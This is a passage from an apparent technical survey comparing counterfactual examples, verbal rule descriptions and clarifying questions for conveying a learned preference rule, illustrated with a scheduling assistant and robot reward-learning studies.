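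The same mathematics could be used to find disagreement. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, approximate the set of nearly optimal linear models by an ellipsoid around the best one. If the best model gives case x a score of s, the least favourable model in the ellipsoid gives it s − w, where

w = √(2ε · xᵀM⁻¹x)

Here ε is how much worse a model may fit than the best one, and M measures how fast the fit worsens as the weights move. Turbal and colleagues look for cases where even s − w clears the threshold for approval. An ellipsoid is symmetric, so the most favourable model gives s + w. The models therefore disagree on any case where the threshold lies between s − w and s + w, and a learner could search for those cases and show them to the user.

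### When two rules share a counterfactual

Side-by-side counterfactuals still don't separate H1 from H4, and neither did the assistant's earlier 4 pm explanation. Both rules accept the 5 pm version and reject every version closer to the original, so both produce the same sentence.

Either moving the meeting or shrinking it would satisfy H4, but a search for the nearest change finds only the closer of the two. Moving the meeting has a distance of 1/2, and removing four people has a distance of 4/3. If this user's meeting sizes had a MAD of more than eight people, removing four would have a distance of less than 0.5. H4's counterfactual would then be the eight-person version, and the user could tell the two rules apart. Whether the explanation separates the hypotheses here therefore depends on the distance measure, which has nothing to do with either rule.

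Starting from a different meeting can also help tell the hypotheses apart. For an 8 pm meeting of nine people, H1's nearest change is still moving it to 5 pm, at a distance of 1.5, but H4's is dropping one person, at a distance of 0.33. An assistant could pick past decisions for which its hypotheses have different counterfactuals. But users normally ask about the decision that surprised them, which may not be one of these.

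Sometimes two changes tie for nearest. Under H4, a 9 pm meeting of 14 people is 2 units from acceptance whether it moves four hours or loses six people, so a program that reports one counterfactual has to choose arbitrarily. Wachter and colleagues think several varied counterfactuals are often more helpful than the closest one, and they generate them by starting the search from different random points. For the original 6 pm meeting, H4 would then give "at 5 pm, or with eight people", while H1 would give only "at 5 pm".

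The user can tell these apart only by trusting that H1's list is complete. Wachter and colleagues warn against assuming that a variable doesn't matter because a counterfactual leaves it out. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students did not, so anyone who saw only those might have concluded that race was irrelevant.

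### Points and ranges

The examples so far are *point counterfactuals*, which give one alternative value for each feature they change. An *interval counterfactual* gives a range of values. The newer methods return a lower and an upper bound for each feature, according to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two forms in a study of 236 people.

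Ranges can distinguish rules that have the same nearest change. Suppose a fifth rule, H5, says that the user declines anything after 5 pm or before 9 am, which also fits all four refusals. For the 6 pm meeting, the nearest change under both H1 and H5 is to 5 pm, and listing more features wouldn't help because both rules depend only on time. The ranges differ, though: "any time up to 5 pm" under H1 and "between 9 am and 5 pm" under H5. A user who likes early starts would immediately see that H5 is wrong.

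A single set of ranges can't describe every rule, though. H4 accepts early meetings of any size and small meetings at any hour. Any single pair of time and size ranges that covers all of these also includes the large evening meetings that H4 declines. The assistant would need to give two sets of ranges, which would more or less describe the rule in words.

### Close by whose measure?

Calling a counterfactual "nearest" suggests that people would find it nearest too. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this with 20 online workers, who imagined being refused a loan and chose between two sets of changes that would get it approved. The standard formula divides each change by the range of that feature and adds up the results. In 63.81% of cases, people preferred the option that was closer by this formula,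 when guessing would give 50%. The researchers had picked only pairs on which the standard formula disagreed with a second one, in which they had weighted the features themselves, so the figure might be higher for ordinary pairs. The second formula predicted only 36% of the choices, because people disagreed with the researchers, and with one another, about which changes were hard.

In a second study, Choudhury and colleagues estimated personal weights for 41 people from 25 choices each. When these participants returned for another session, they preferred the option that was closer by their own weights 80.2% of the time. They also had limits, and one person ruled out any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Both studies were about hypothetical loans, so the weights may not carry over to other decisions.

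More importantly, these people were deciding what to do. A user who wants to know what the assistant has learned has a different purpose, and measuring closeness by effort can work against it. Developers often forbid changes that a person can't make. Jabbari, for instance, freezes such features in experiments on finding achievable changes. This makes sense when advising a loan applicant, but freezing race in the law school example would have hidden the most important thing the counterfactuals revealed. Likewise, an assistant that never suggested changing the department, because the user can't choose who invites them, would never reveal H3.

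### What people prefer

Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, generate counterfactuals for homes and offices whose devices follow if-then rules, and also favour changes the user can make. In their example, Alice finds a lamp on when she wanted a dark room. The rules that keep it on depend on the hour and the sunset, which she can't change, so the system tells her that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. This is true, but she is in the room, and she still doesn't know about the rule that turns the lamp on after 5 pm.

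In one study, 17 people recruited through personal contacts saw six scenes in which a device did something confusing. For each scene, they ranked a counterfactual explanation, a causal one ("because...") and no explanation. They had no clear overall preference between the two kinds of explanation. They preferred causal explanations when time was short, and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix the problem and the explanation suggested something they could do. They found the causal wording much clearer (average rating 4.24, against 2.94 for the counterfactuals). They rated the content of the counterfactuals slightly higher, at 3.65 against 3.53, but this difference means very little with only 17 people.

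The two explanations in a scene often contained different facts. For example, when the lights were at 70%, the causal explanation was that only one person was in the room, while the counterfactual explanation was that connecting a device to the projector would have raised the lights to 100%. Participants may have preferred one fact to the other, regardless of whether it was phrased as a cause or a counterfactual.

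Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared counterfactual and causal explanations with the same content. In their first experiment, 177 people saw 16 decisions by an app that judged either whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving or whether a chemical was safe to handle. Some participants read explanations like "Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more", and others read ones like "Zoe was under the limit because she drank little." All participants rated how helpful each explanation was, then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases.

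People rated the counterfactuals as more helpful but predicted no better after reading them. Both groups did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, with about 66% correct for alcohol and 56% for chemicals. A developer who chose counterfactuals because of the ratings would not have made users any better at predicting what the app would do. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated this experiment with seven language models in place of people and reached most of the same conclusions, but that is evidence about how well the models stand in for people.

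Celar and Byrne suggest that people who hear a counterfactual imagine both what happened and what might have happened, while people who hear a causal statement at first imagine only what happened. Imagining what might have happened provides more information but takes more effort. That effort could also explain why Trapp and colleagues' participants wanted causal explanations when they were in a hurry.

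In a second experiment, 173 people decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals matched the app's correct verdicts somewhat more often, but this advantage appeared only when it was safe to go ahead. When it was dangerous, people did better after causal explanations. Celar and Byrne suggest that a sentence has more force when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions it when the person was safe ("she would have been over the limit if..."), and a causal explanation mentions it when she wasn't ("she was over the limit because..."). Some of the benefit may therefore come from naming the danger, which a causal explanation could do just as well. Neither experiment included a group that read no explanations, so the results can't show how much either form helped.

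Celar and Byrne also ran versions in which the app's decisions were all wrong. People then found the explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, the reverse of what happened when the app was right. Most people know that drinking on an empty stomach doesn't keep a driver under the limit, but few could say whether a chemical's rating made it safe.

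## The case for describing the hypotheses in words

A sentence can state a whole rule, while a counterfactual explanation describes the rule only near one decision the system has already made. For example, "I think you decline meetings only when they are both late and large" covers meetings that nobody has scheduled yet. It also names the two relevant features, so the user doesn't have to work them out from a list of cases.

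### How many cases a sentence replaces

Suppose the scheduling assistant has settled on H4, the rule in that sentence, and needs to tell the user. From the sentence alone, the user can work out how the rule applies to all eight kinds of meeting in the table. The number of examples needed to convey the same information depends on which other rules the user thinks the assistant might be following.

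If the user knows the four candidate rules, two examples are enough. Accepting a small 6 pm meeting from the suspect department rules out H1 and H3, and accepting a large 10 am meeting rules out H2. A user who knows only that the assistant declines meetings with some particular combination of features needs a third example. Seeing the assistant decline a large 6 pm meeting from another department shows them that the department is irrelevant. A user who assumes nothing about the rule needs to see all eight kinds of meeting. With ten yes-or-no features there would be 1,024 kinds, but the sentence stating the rule would stay the same length.

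The sentence needs careful wording. "You decline meetings that are late and large, but not ones that are just late" sounds like H4, but it is also true under H2, because it doesn't cover large morning meetings.

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared words with demonstrations for teaching rules much like the assistant's. In an online game, objects varied in colour, shape and fill, and each of the eight kinds was worth either plus or minus one point. One player knew the values and taught them to a partner, either by sending chat messages or by playing the level while the partner watched. After ten rounds, the partner gave the value of each kind. Across 208 pairs, people taught in words got more of the values right, and their lead grew as the rules became more complicated. People taught by demonstration tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, although the evidence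 for this was weaker. For instance, a partner who watched the teacher collect mostly triangles might decide that all triangles were good.

This comparison probably understates what well-chosen examples can do. Most demonstrators in a follow-up experiment played for the highest score, whereas a contrastive example is chosen to separate the rival rules. The advantage of words may also be small for a rule as simple as H4. Stating the game's rules in full took one, four or six mentions of a feature, and stating H4 takes two. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern in simulations with neural networks, where demonstrations worked better for simple tasks and language for harder ones.

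Rules with conditions are especially awkward to teach by example, as Desai, Karkare and colleagues (2015) point out in *Program Synthesis using Natural Language*. One of their text-editing tasks is to remove the first word of every line that starts with a number. The user's examples have to include lines that start with a number and lines that don't, and each further condition adds more combinations to cover. For some tasks, such as looking up flights, Desai and colleagues say it isn't clear what an example would be.

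### Asking about the difference

Zhong and colleagues doubted that non-experts could judge a paraphrase of a complicated program, such as the faulty one that matched cat owners with dog owners by first name. But an AI can ask about just the point in dispute instead of paraphrasing the whole program: "If a cat owner and a dog owner are different people with the same first name, should the list include that name?"

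Socrates, the tool built by Barnaby and colleagues, writes questions of this kind. It starts with a finite set of programs that fit the user's examples. For each pair, it finds the input conditions under which the two programs would give different outputs, such as "Alice isn't smiling but someone else is". It combines some of these conditions into a *precondition*, which describes the inputs the question will be about.

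Socrates then groups the programs that would do the same thing with those inputs. If there are too many groups for a short menu, it merges them into three or four of similar size. For each group, it finds the shortest *postcondition* it can, a statement about the output that is true for that group and false for the others. The language model GPT-4o turns the precondition and postconditions into a multiple-choice question in English. The user's choice eliminates every program in the other groups, and Socrates repeats the process until all the remaining programs are equivalent.

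Because each candidate has to fit exactly one option, the options must be *mutually exclusive* and must *cover* all the candidates. The scheduling assistant could ask what to do with small evening meetings and offer three answers:

- decline them all (H1)
- decline only those from the suspect department (H3)
- accept them all (H2 and H4)

Without the word "only", H1 would fit both of the first two options, because H1 also means declining those meetings. A user who follows H3 would have nothing to choose if the middle option were left out.

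Barnaby and colleagues score a question Q by its *disambiguation power*, the share of candidates that even the least helpful answer would eliminate:

DP(Q) = 1 − (largest nᵢ) / N

Here N is the number of candidates and nᵢ is the number that fit option i. For the question about small evening meetings, the largest group contains two of the four candidate rules, so the disambiguation power is 0.5. A question only about a small 6 pm meeting from another department scores 0.25, because that meeting fits three of the four rules. Unlike information gain, this measure does not account for how probable each candidate is.

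The three-way question has an information gain of 1.52 bits, compared with at most one bit for any yes-or-no question. It replaces two contrastive examples, one from the suspect department and one from elsewhere.

A question that eliminates many candidates may still be too complicated to answer. The ideal question therefore maximises

DP(Q) − λ · C(Q)

where C(Q) measures the question's complexity, for example by counting its conditions, and λ sets how much simplicity matters. If λ is 0.1, it is worth adding two conditions to eliminate another quarter of the candidates, but not three. Socrates also builds its preconditions only by joining simple conditions with "and". That rules out some good questions. "If a meeting is late or large but not both, should I decline only the late ones, only the large ones, only those from the suspect department, or none?" would identify the user's rule in one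 go.

Searching for the best combination of precondition and options would take too long, so Socrates chooses the precondition first. It looks for one that separates as many pairs of programs as possible, again with a penalty for complexity. When Barnaby and colleagues had Socrates accept any precondition that separated at least one pair, the preconditions became a third simpler, but Socrates needed about twice as many questions.

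### The photo question

In the opening example from Barnaby and colleagues, Alice has supplied one photo in which only her own face is clear. Socrates asks her to imagine another photo with three people in it and say which faces should stay clear. In the imagined photo, Alice is blonde and smiling but not leftmost. Person X is smiling and leftmost but not blonde. Person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor leftmost.

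| Candidate program | Faces left clear | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Alice | Only Alice |
| Blur everyone who isn't smiling | Alice, X | Alice and Person X |
| Blur everyone who isn't blonde | Alice, Y | Alice and Person Y |
| Blur everyone except the leftmost person | X | None of the above |

Every answer eliminates three of these four candidates, so the disambiguation power is 0.75. Alice can answer without marking any faces, and nobody has to find or create a photo of exactly these people. Barnaby and colleagues use words partly because they consider reliably generating such an image an unsolved problem.

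Socrates could misinterpret the last option, "none of the above." If these were the only candidates, it would interpret that answer to mean that Alice wanted the leftmost face clear. But Alice might choose it because she wants everyone's face clear, or because she wants to keep X and Y clear and blur herself. Coverage guarantees an option for every candidate, but not for everything a user might want. Barnaby and colleagues' proof that Socrates finds the intended program likewise assumes that the program is in the candidate set and that the user answers correctly.

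### Agreeing on a list of inputs

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks: reshaping tables, reorganising nested data in the JSON format, editing photos and searching for photos. The candidate set always included the right program, and a simulated user answered every question correctly. Socrates found the right program every time. On the table and JSON tasks, SampleSy and LearnSy, which ask the user for the output on a chosen input, succeeded 77.5% and 76.2% of the time. On the photo tasks, a similar method called SmartLabel succeeded 85.5% of the time.

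Most of the failures occurred because the three older methods choose their questions from a fixed list of inputs and stop when the remaining candidates agree on every input in the list. They then return one of those candidates at random, even though the candidates can still differ on inputs outside the list.

The scheduling assistant would have this problem if it could only ask about meetings from last month's calendar and none of them were large morning meetings. H2 and H4 would then agree on every meeting it could ask about, so it would have to guess between them even if the user answered every question correctly. It might not discover a wrong guess until someone scheduled a large meeting at 10 am.

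The 100% score is therefore weak evidence for words over examples. Socrates did better mainly because it reasons about all possible inputs, and a learner can do that while still showing the user a concrete case, as Jha and colleagues' solver did for binary numbers in 2010. The size of the list also mattered. For the table and JSON tasks, Barnaby and colleagues made synthetic lists as large as they could while still letting every method produce a question within ten seconds. Longer lists would probably have narrowed the gap, but questions would have taken longer to produce.

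Words have an advantage when inputs are complicated, because Socrates only has to describe an input instead of producing it. A solver can easily produce a binary number that satisfies a set of conditions, but producing a suitable photo is much harder.

Socrates's guarantee covers only a fixed number of loop repetitions, so two programs with loops could still differ after that point. Barnaby and colleagues therefore checked the final programs by hand. Socrates also needed more questions on the JSON tasks, averaging 5.6 compared with 2.6 for SampleSy and 3.4 for LearnSy, but it needed about as many as the other methods on the other tasks.

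### A case described in words

The photo question has features of both a verbal description and a contrastive example. It uses only words, but it describes one scene for which the candidates give different results. One of Socrates's table questions is even more specific. It gives the size of a table and the values of two cells, then asks what the output would look like.

Socrates's method of choosing preconditions favours questions like these, because it counts two programs as separated only if they differ on *every* input the precondition describes. "Small evening meetings" doesn't separate H1 from H3, because both rules decline such meetings when they come from the suspect department. That precondition separates only two of the six pairs of rules, and adding "from the suspect department" raises the number to four. Adding conditions tends to narrow a class of inputs to nearly a single case.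 It can also make the answer less informative, since the narrower question has only two possible answers and yields 0.97 bits, compared with 1.52 for the three-way question.

Unlike a case shown in full, a case described in words can leave out everything that doesn't matter. For example, Alice doesn't need to know what the people in the imaginary photo are wearing. Barnaby and colleagues also mention an older system that shows "abstract examples", in which symbols stand for many possible inputs and outputs. The user either accepts the pattern or supplies a concrete case that breaks it.

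### Checking the English

Socrates's guarantees apply to its logical formulas, but the user answers a question in English. Barnaby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing formally checks GPT-4o's translation and that a mistake could lead someone to choose the wrong answer. They call the risk negligible in practice because the formulas use a small set of well-defined terms. That is plausible, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But their test couldn't measure the risk, because its simulated user was designed to answer correctly. In the scheduling question, dropping the word "only" would make two options overlap.

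When a language model describes its own rule instead of translating a formula, the description may also be unfaithful.

People can misjudge a description even when the translation is direct. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people the rules a team of robots would follow in capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They were right only 45% of the time, and the format of the rules (formulas, English text or a decision tree) made no significant difference. They also tended to approve whatever rules they were shown. When the rules allowed the team to lose, people missed this more than half the time, and they felt almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

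That task was much harder than answering one of Socrates's questions, since people had to imagine every plan that a long list of rules permitted. The tendency to approve is more worrying, because it could affect simple questions too. A question such as "I think you avoid late meetings; is that right?" invites the user to say yes. Asking the user to choose among several behaviours may reduce this tendency, because there is no single statement to approve.

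### What counts as late?

Ordinary words can also mean different things to different people. "You avoid late meetings" doesn't specify whether the user avoids all of them or only most. Linguists call unquantified statements like this *generics*. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, how widely various research findings applied. Laypeople took generics to apply more widely than most scientists did, and the chatbots took them to apply more widely still. All the statements were about science, so the results may not carry over to calendars. If they do, an assistant that writes "you avoid late meetings" could mean a broader rule than the one the user agrees to.

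Participants also thought that a finding applied less widely when it was written in the past tense. "You declined four meetings that started after 5 pm" might therefore be safer for the assistant to write. It gives a precise time and doesn't suggest that the pattern always holds, although it reveals less about what the assistant will do next.

People have similar trouble when they write descriptions themselves. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) reports that people conveyed how they wanted objects arranged in a box better by demonstrating than by writing a formal specification. Their plain English descriptions often left things out or used words oddly. For example, some people wrote of objects "clustering" around a corner.

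Verbal descriptions also work only if both sides can name the relevant features. In their second experiment, Sumers and colleagues hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers, who could still see where the good and bad objects were. Those using chat resorted to describing positions, such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which was of little use in the next round. Hiding the features hardly affected demonstrations, and people taught that way did better than those taught by chat, even when the rule was simple. *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier study, found that colour terms made up 13.0% of the words from teachers who could see everything and 1.7% from those with a partial view. An assistant could be in a similar position if it had learned to rely on some mixture of sender, weekday and invitation length that has no name. A few examples might then give the user a better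 idea of the rule than any sentence the assistant could write.

The user and the software can apply even a familiar word differently without the user noticing. The photo programs rely on neural networks to detect who is smiling, and Barnaby and colleagues note that such networks sometimes mislabel objects or miss them. When a question states that Person X is smiling, the user has to accept it. A real photo could show that the software has labeled what the user considers a grimace as a smile.

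### When more questions make things worse

A system that is unsure about the wording could ask more questions. In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps language models write specifications in Lean, a language whose statements a computer can check. Each specification had a precondition, which states what inputs a program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its output.

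Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a short description of each of 189 programming tasks and asked up to three or up to ten questions. A simulated developer who could see the correct specification answered them. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote a fuller description in English, which either the same model or another one translated into Lean. A specification passed if it compiled as valid Lean and its meaning was correct according to an automatic checker.

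| Model writing the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

When Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, asking questions lowered its score, and allowing more questions lowered it further. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score without questions but scored lower when Sonnet 4.6 could ask up to ten. On the 81 harder tasks, Sonnet 5's score fell from 51.9% to 39.5%.

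These overall falls could be due to chance. For Sonnet 4.6 with up to ten questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 12.2 percentage points to a gain of 3.7. The gain for GPT-5.6 is borderline, with an interval from about zero to 12.7 points. Sonnet 4.6 also held new conversations for each row, so the model writing the Lean may not account for all of the differences between rows.

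The simulated developer had the right answers, so if the drops are real, the most likely explanation is that information was lost after the questions. Most of the losses were in the postconditions. When Sonnet 4.6 asked no questions, 162 of its specifications compiled, compared with 147 when it could ask up to three and 145 when it could ask up to ten. The share of compiled specifications that passed rose slightly, from 70% with no questions to 74% with up to three and 73% with up to ten. The fuller descriptions may have contained useful information that the model then had difficulty expressing in Lean.

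Systems that let people reply freely have to turn each reply into a rule. Socrates avoids this step because each of its options is already attached to a group of programs.

Some of the questions in Allaham and colleagues' study would also confuse an ordinary user. For a task about finding the longest opening stretch that two lists share, Sonnet 4.6 asked how many separate conditions the postcondition should have, and the developer listed five. The new specification passed. With the old one, the checker had been unable to decide some of the tests but had never found a mistake. The improvement may therefore have come from putting the specification in a form the checker could handle, rather than from a better understanding of what the developer wanted.

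Asking better questions can matter more than asking many. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from full image descriptions and trained an assistant to recover as many as possible by questioning a simulated user. They tested it with 76 people over 456 sessions. People answered fewer questions and produced images that matched a reference picture better with the trained assistant than with the untrained version.

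Another approach is to check that a question matters before asking it. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose questions about a programming task, each with two plausible answers. The model writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. CONTRA keeps a question only if, on at least one input, at least two of the three programs for one answer agree on an output and at least two of the three for the other agree on a different output. It also discards questions that the task description already answers.

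Averaged over four models, 45.4% of CONTRA's questions matched ones the benchmark listed as necessary, and CONTRA found 38.0% of the necessary questions. When the models decided what to ask on their own, the figures were 41.6% and 19.3%. By this standard, more than half of CONTRA's questions were still unnecessary. In a test with one of the models, GPT-5-mini, the check on program outputs removed some useful questions as well as useless ones.

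A similar check could catch some of Socrates's translation errors. A second model could write programs from the English options, and Socrates could run them to see whether they behaved like the groups the options were meant to describe. That would probably expose a missing "only". It would be less likely to catch a misunderstanding over a word like "late", which both models might interpret as after 5 pm when the user means after 8.

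## The case for pairing examples with words

A user and an assistant can agree on a verbal description but disagree about what counts as "late", and a contrastive example doesn't show the user which feature the assistant is asking about. Using both might fix these problems. The assistant can name the feature it is unsure about, then ask the user to judge a specific case: "I'm not sure whether size matters to you. Would you accept this 10 am meeting with 12 people?"

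Most of the evidence for this combination comes from robots that are learning an objective.

### Choosing between two movements

Suppose a robot arm is learning to carry a cup of coffee across a table. It scores each possible movement ξ by its weighted features, as in the calendar example:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Each φ is a feature summed over the whole movement, such as the distance the arm keeps from a laptop or from a person, and each w is a weight the robot has to learn.

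A person can teach the robot the weights by guiding its arm through the task, but it is hard to keep the cup upright, stay low and avoid the laptop and the person at once. With a preference query, they only have to pick the better of two movements. The pair is a contrastive example if some candidate weights favour one movement and some favour the other. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can also, in principle, leave less ambiguity about the weights than demonstrations. This is because a demonstration only shows that one movement is at least as good as others with the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two movements.

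A person's choice between examples doesn't show the reason for it. If someone picks a movement that stays farther from both the laptop and the person, the robot can't tell which distance they cared about. They also may not know what the robot was trying to find out.

### What a pair of movements can show by itself

Choosing the two movements carefully can solve part of this problem without words. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows it should stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The robot would learn about height from the answer, but the person would probably think it was confused about stacking too.

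Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. A feature that stays the same in both movements looks settled, and one that varies looks uncertain. Their robot chooses the question Q that maximises

I(Q) + λ · b(Q)

Here I(Q) is the information gain, and b(Q) is how strongly a person who had seen this question and the previous few would believe in the robot's actual state of learning. The designer sets λ according to how much that belief matters. In the dishes example, both movements would now stack the dishes, but one would stay low throughout and the other would start high.

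Ten people taught a real robot arm to sort cups, and the researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions chosen with the combined formula, the participants recognised that the robot had learned two of the three preferences and not the third, whereas after twelve chosen only for information gain, they were unsure whether it had learned any. In another task, they could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it typically was after two to four questions. They stopped after about six questions with the combined formula, but continued to the limit of twelve with information gain alone.

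Gaining these benefits didn't noticeably slow the robot's learning. Ten participants in a separate study rated the final behaviour about equally under both methods. In simulation, though, a robot that ignored information gain altogether learned no faster than one that asked random questions.

Some participants still didn't know which part of a question to focus on. If one movement had the right height and the other stacked the dishes properly, they weren't sure which to pick. A sentence naming the feature would address this confusion directly. In an online follow-up with 50 people, varying one feature at a time made no significant difference to how well people could tell what the robot knew, but the survey didn't test whether doing so would make the questions easier to answer.

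### Asking people what mattered

In some systems, the person supplies the words. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) showed people two ways for a simulated car to drive, asked which they preferred, and then asked which feature was most responsible for their preference. Ten people answered 20 questions with the follow-up and 20 without it. When they later compared the driving styles the car learned from each set, they chose the one learned with the follow-up 74% of the time.

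In a small pilot, people also made more consistent choices when they had to name a feature. The estimates imply that if one movement scored half a point higher than the other, people would pick it 94% of the time with the follow-up question and 69% of the time without it. Thinking about the reason for their choice may have helped, but Basu and colleagues point out that the questions were also different. Their algorithm picked pairs that differed on only a few features, which probably made them easier to compare.

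A learner can also infer from a person's reason which features don't matter. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare mushrooms and describe the features behind their choice. They assumed that any feature a person left out was irrelevant to that choice, so they created new comparisons by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the same answer. If the mushrooms differ on six features and the person mentions one, a single comparison yields up to 31 more.

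In a study of 36 people, this method learned more accurate objectives than comparisons alone, especially when few features mattered. People who wrote descriptions didn't report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only made comparisons. But they were using scoring rules the researchers had given them. People describing their own wishes may not know all their reasons or may leave some out. A user who follows H4 and declines a large evening meeting could easily explain, "It's too late." An assistant that treated size as irrelevant would then conclude that the user would decline small evening meetings too.

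People's words also don't always correspond to the robot's features. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a person corrects a simulated car by turning the steering wheel and explains the correction aloud. A language model works out which features the person means and how their weights should change, and the system relies more on the steering when the words are vague. With simulated users, the words alone worked almost as well as words and steering together. But 15 non-experts often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any one feature, and the system learned significantly better from their words and steering together than from either alone.

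### Naming the doubtful feature

A robot can avoid some of these problems by naming the feature it needs help with, if it can work out which one that is. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary a lot across a person's demonstrations. If someone always keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at very different distances, they probably weren't paying attention to the laptop. They may not care about it, or they may have been too busy with the cup. The demonstrations can't show which, so the robot says it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.

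A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then decides how much variation is unusual by comparing each remaining feature with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator did or didn't attend to it.

Twelve people gave a real robot arm new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current best attempt, or after hearing which feature it was unsure about. People often misidentified the feature that needed work after watching the attempt, but overwhelmingly reported emphasising the right one after hearing its name. On average, the learned objective improved slightly when the robot named the feature and got slightly worse in the other two conditions.

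However, the improvement depended on the robot assuming that the person giving the demonstrations had attended only to the feature it had named. Without this assumption, the learned objective got worse even after the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the same assumption to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Much of the sentence's value therefore came from changing how the robot interpreted what the person did next.

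The sentence also changed how people moved the arm. When it named the distance to the person, participants' average distances from the laptop were over three times as spread out as without guidance, presumably because they paid the laptop less attention. People also interpreted "distance to the laptop" differently. Some moved closer to show what they thought was a safe working distance, while others stayed as far away as they could. The researchers suggest showing the intended behaviour alongside the name.

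### Adding a choice

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the follow-up to that study, Merker and colleagues keep the sentence but replace the extra demonstrations with preference queries. The person no longer has to work out how to demonstrate a distance, because the robot shows two movements with different distances.

The robot first sorts the features into three groups, using the method from the earlier paper. It then adjusts what it believes about their weights:

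| Group | Example | Belief before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance to the laptop | Keep the estimate from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Distance to the person | Treat all possible weights as equally likely |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Assume the weight is close to zero |

To do this, the robot represents its belief about all the weights as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and edits the part for each group of features. For an underspecified feature, it completely flattens the distribution over its weight. For an irrelevant feature, it centres that distribution on zero. The more times out of ten a language model classifies the feature as irrelevant, the narrower the robot makes the distribution.

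Flattening matters because poor demonstrations can make the robot confidently wrong. If the person never paid attention to how close the arm came to them, the robot might conclude that they don't mind the arm passing nearby, and then need several questions to undo that belief. Flattening the belief leaves most of the remaining uncertainty on the neglected feature, so a search for information gain automatically finds movements that differ on it.

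In simulation, robots that started from the adjusted belief, or *informed prior*, scored on average 13.0% higher than robots using the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. Only part of this advantage came from ignoring irrelevant features, since robots that made just that adjustment did better than robots using the standard method but worse than those using the full informed prior. When the sorting wrongly put a well-taught feature in the underspecified group, the robot discarded good information and had to relearn it.

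### How the sentence changes the meaning of an answer

The robot also tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it when comparing the movements. It then assumes that they do so. In its model, the probability that someone chooses movement A over movement B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗwₗ[φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)]))

The sum runs over all the features, and βₗ is how much attention the person pays to feature l. Without the sentence, every β has the same positive value. Adding the sentence sets β to zero for all features except the underspecified ones, which keep that value.

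Suppose the person's true weights are 0.6 for distance from the laptop and 0.4 for distance from themselves. Movement A stays 3 units farther from the person than movement B but passes 3 units closer to the laptop. Let β be 1 for any feature the person attends to.

- Without the sentence, the sum is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.6, so the person chooses A 35% of the time.
- With the sentence, the laptop drops out. The sum is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the person chooses A 77% of the time.

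The sentence changes which movement the robot expects the person to pick, even though the person's wishes are the same in both cases. If they ignore the sentence and weigh both distances, the robot will misread them. Suppose the robot thinks the weight for distance from the person is equally likely to be 0.4 or −0.4, with the negative weight meaning that they want the cup within reach. The person picks B to protect the laptop. A robot that assumes they considered only the cup's distance from them lowers the probability of 0.4 from 50% to 23%, while one that assumes they considered everything lowers it only to 40%.

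### The study with people

Merker and colleagues tested the informed prior and the sentence separately and together. Twelve people used all four versions of the system and answered ten questions for each of two tasks. The robot had been poorly taught about the laptop in one task and about the person in the other.

| Starting belief | Sentence naming the feature | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 = favourite) |
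|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Standard | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Informed | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

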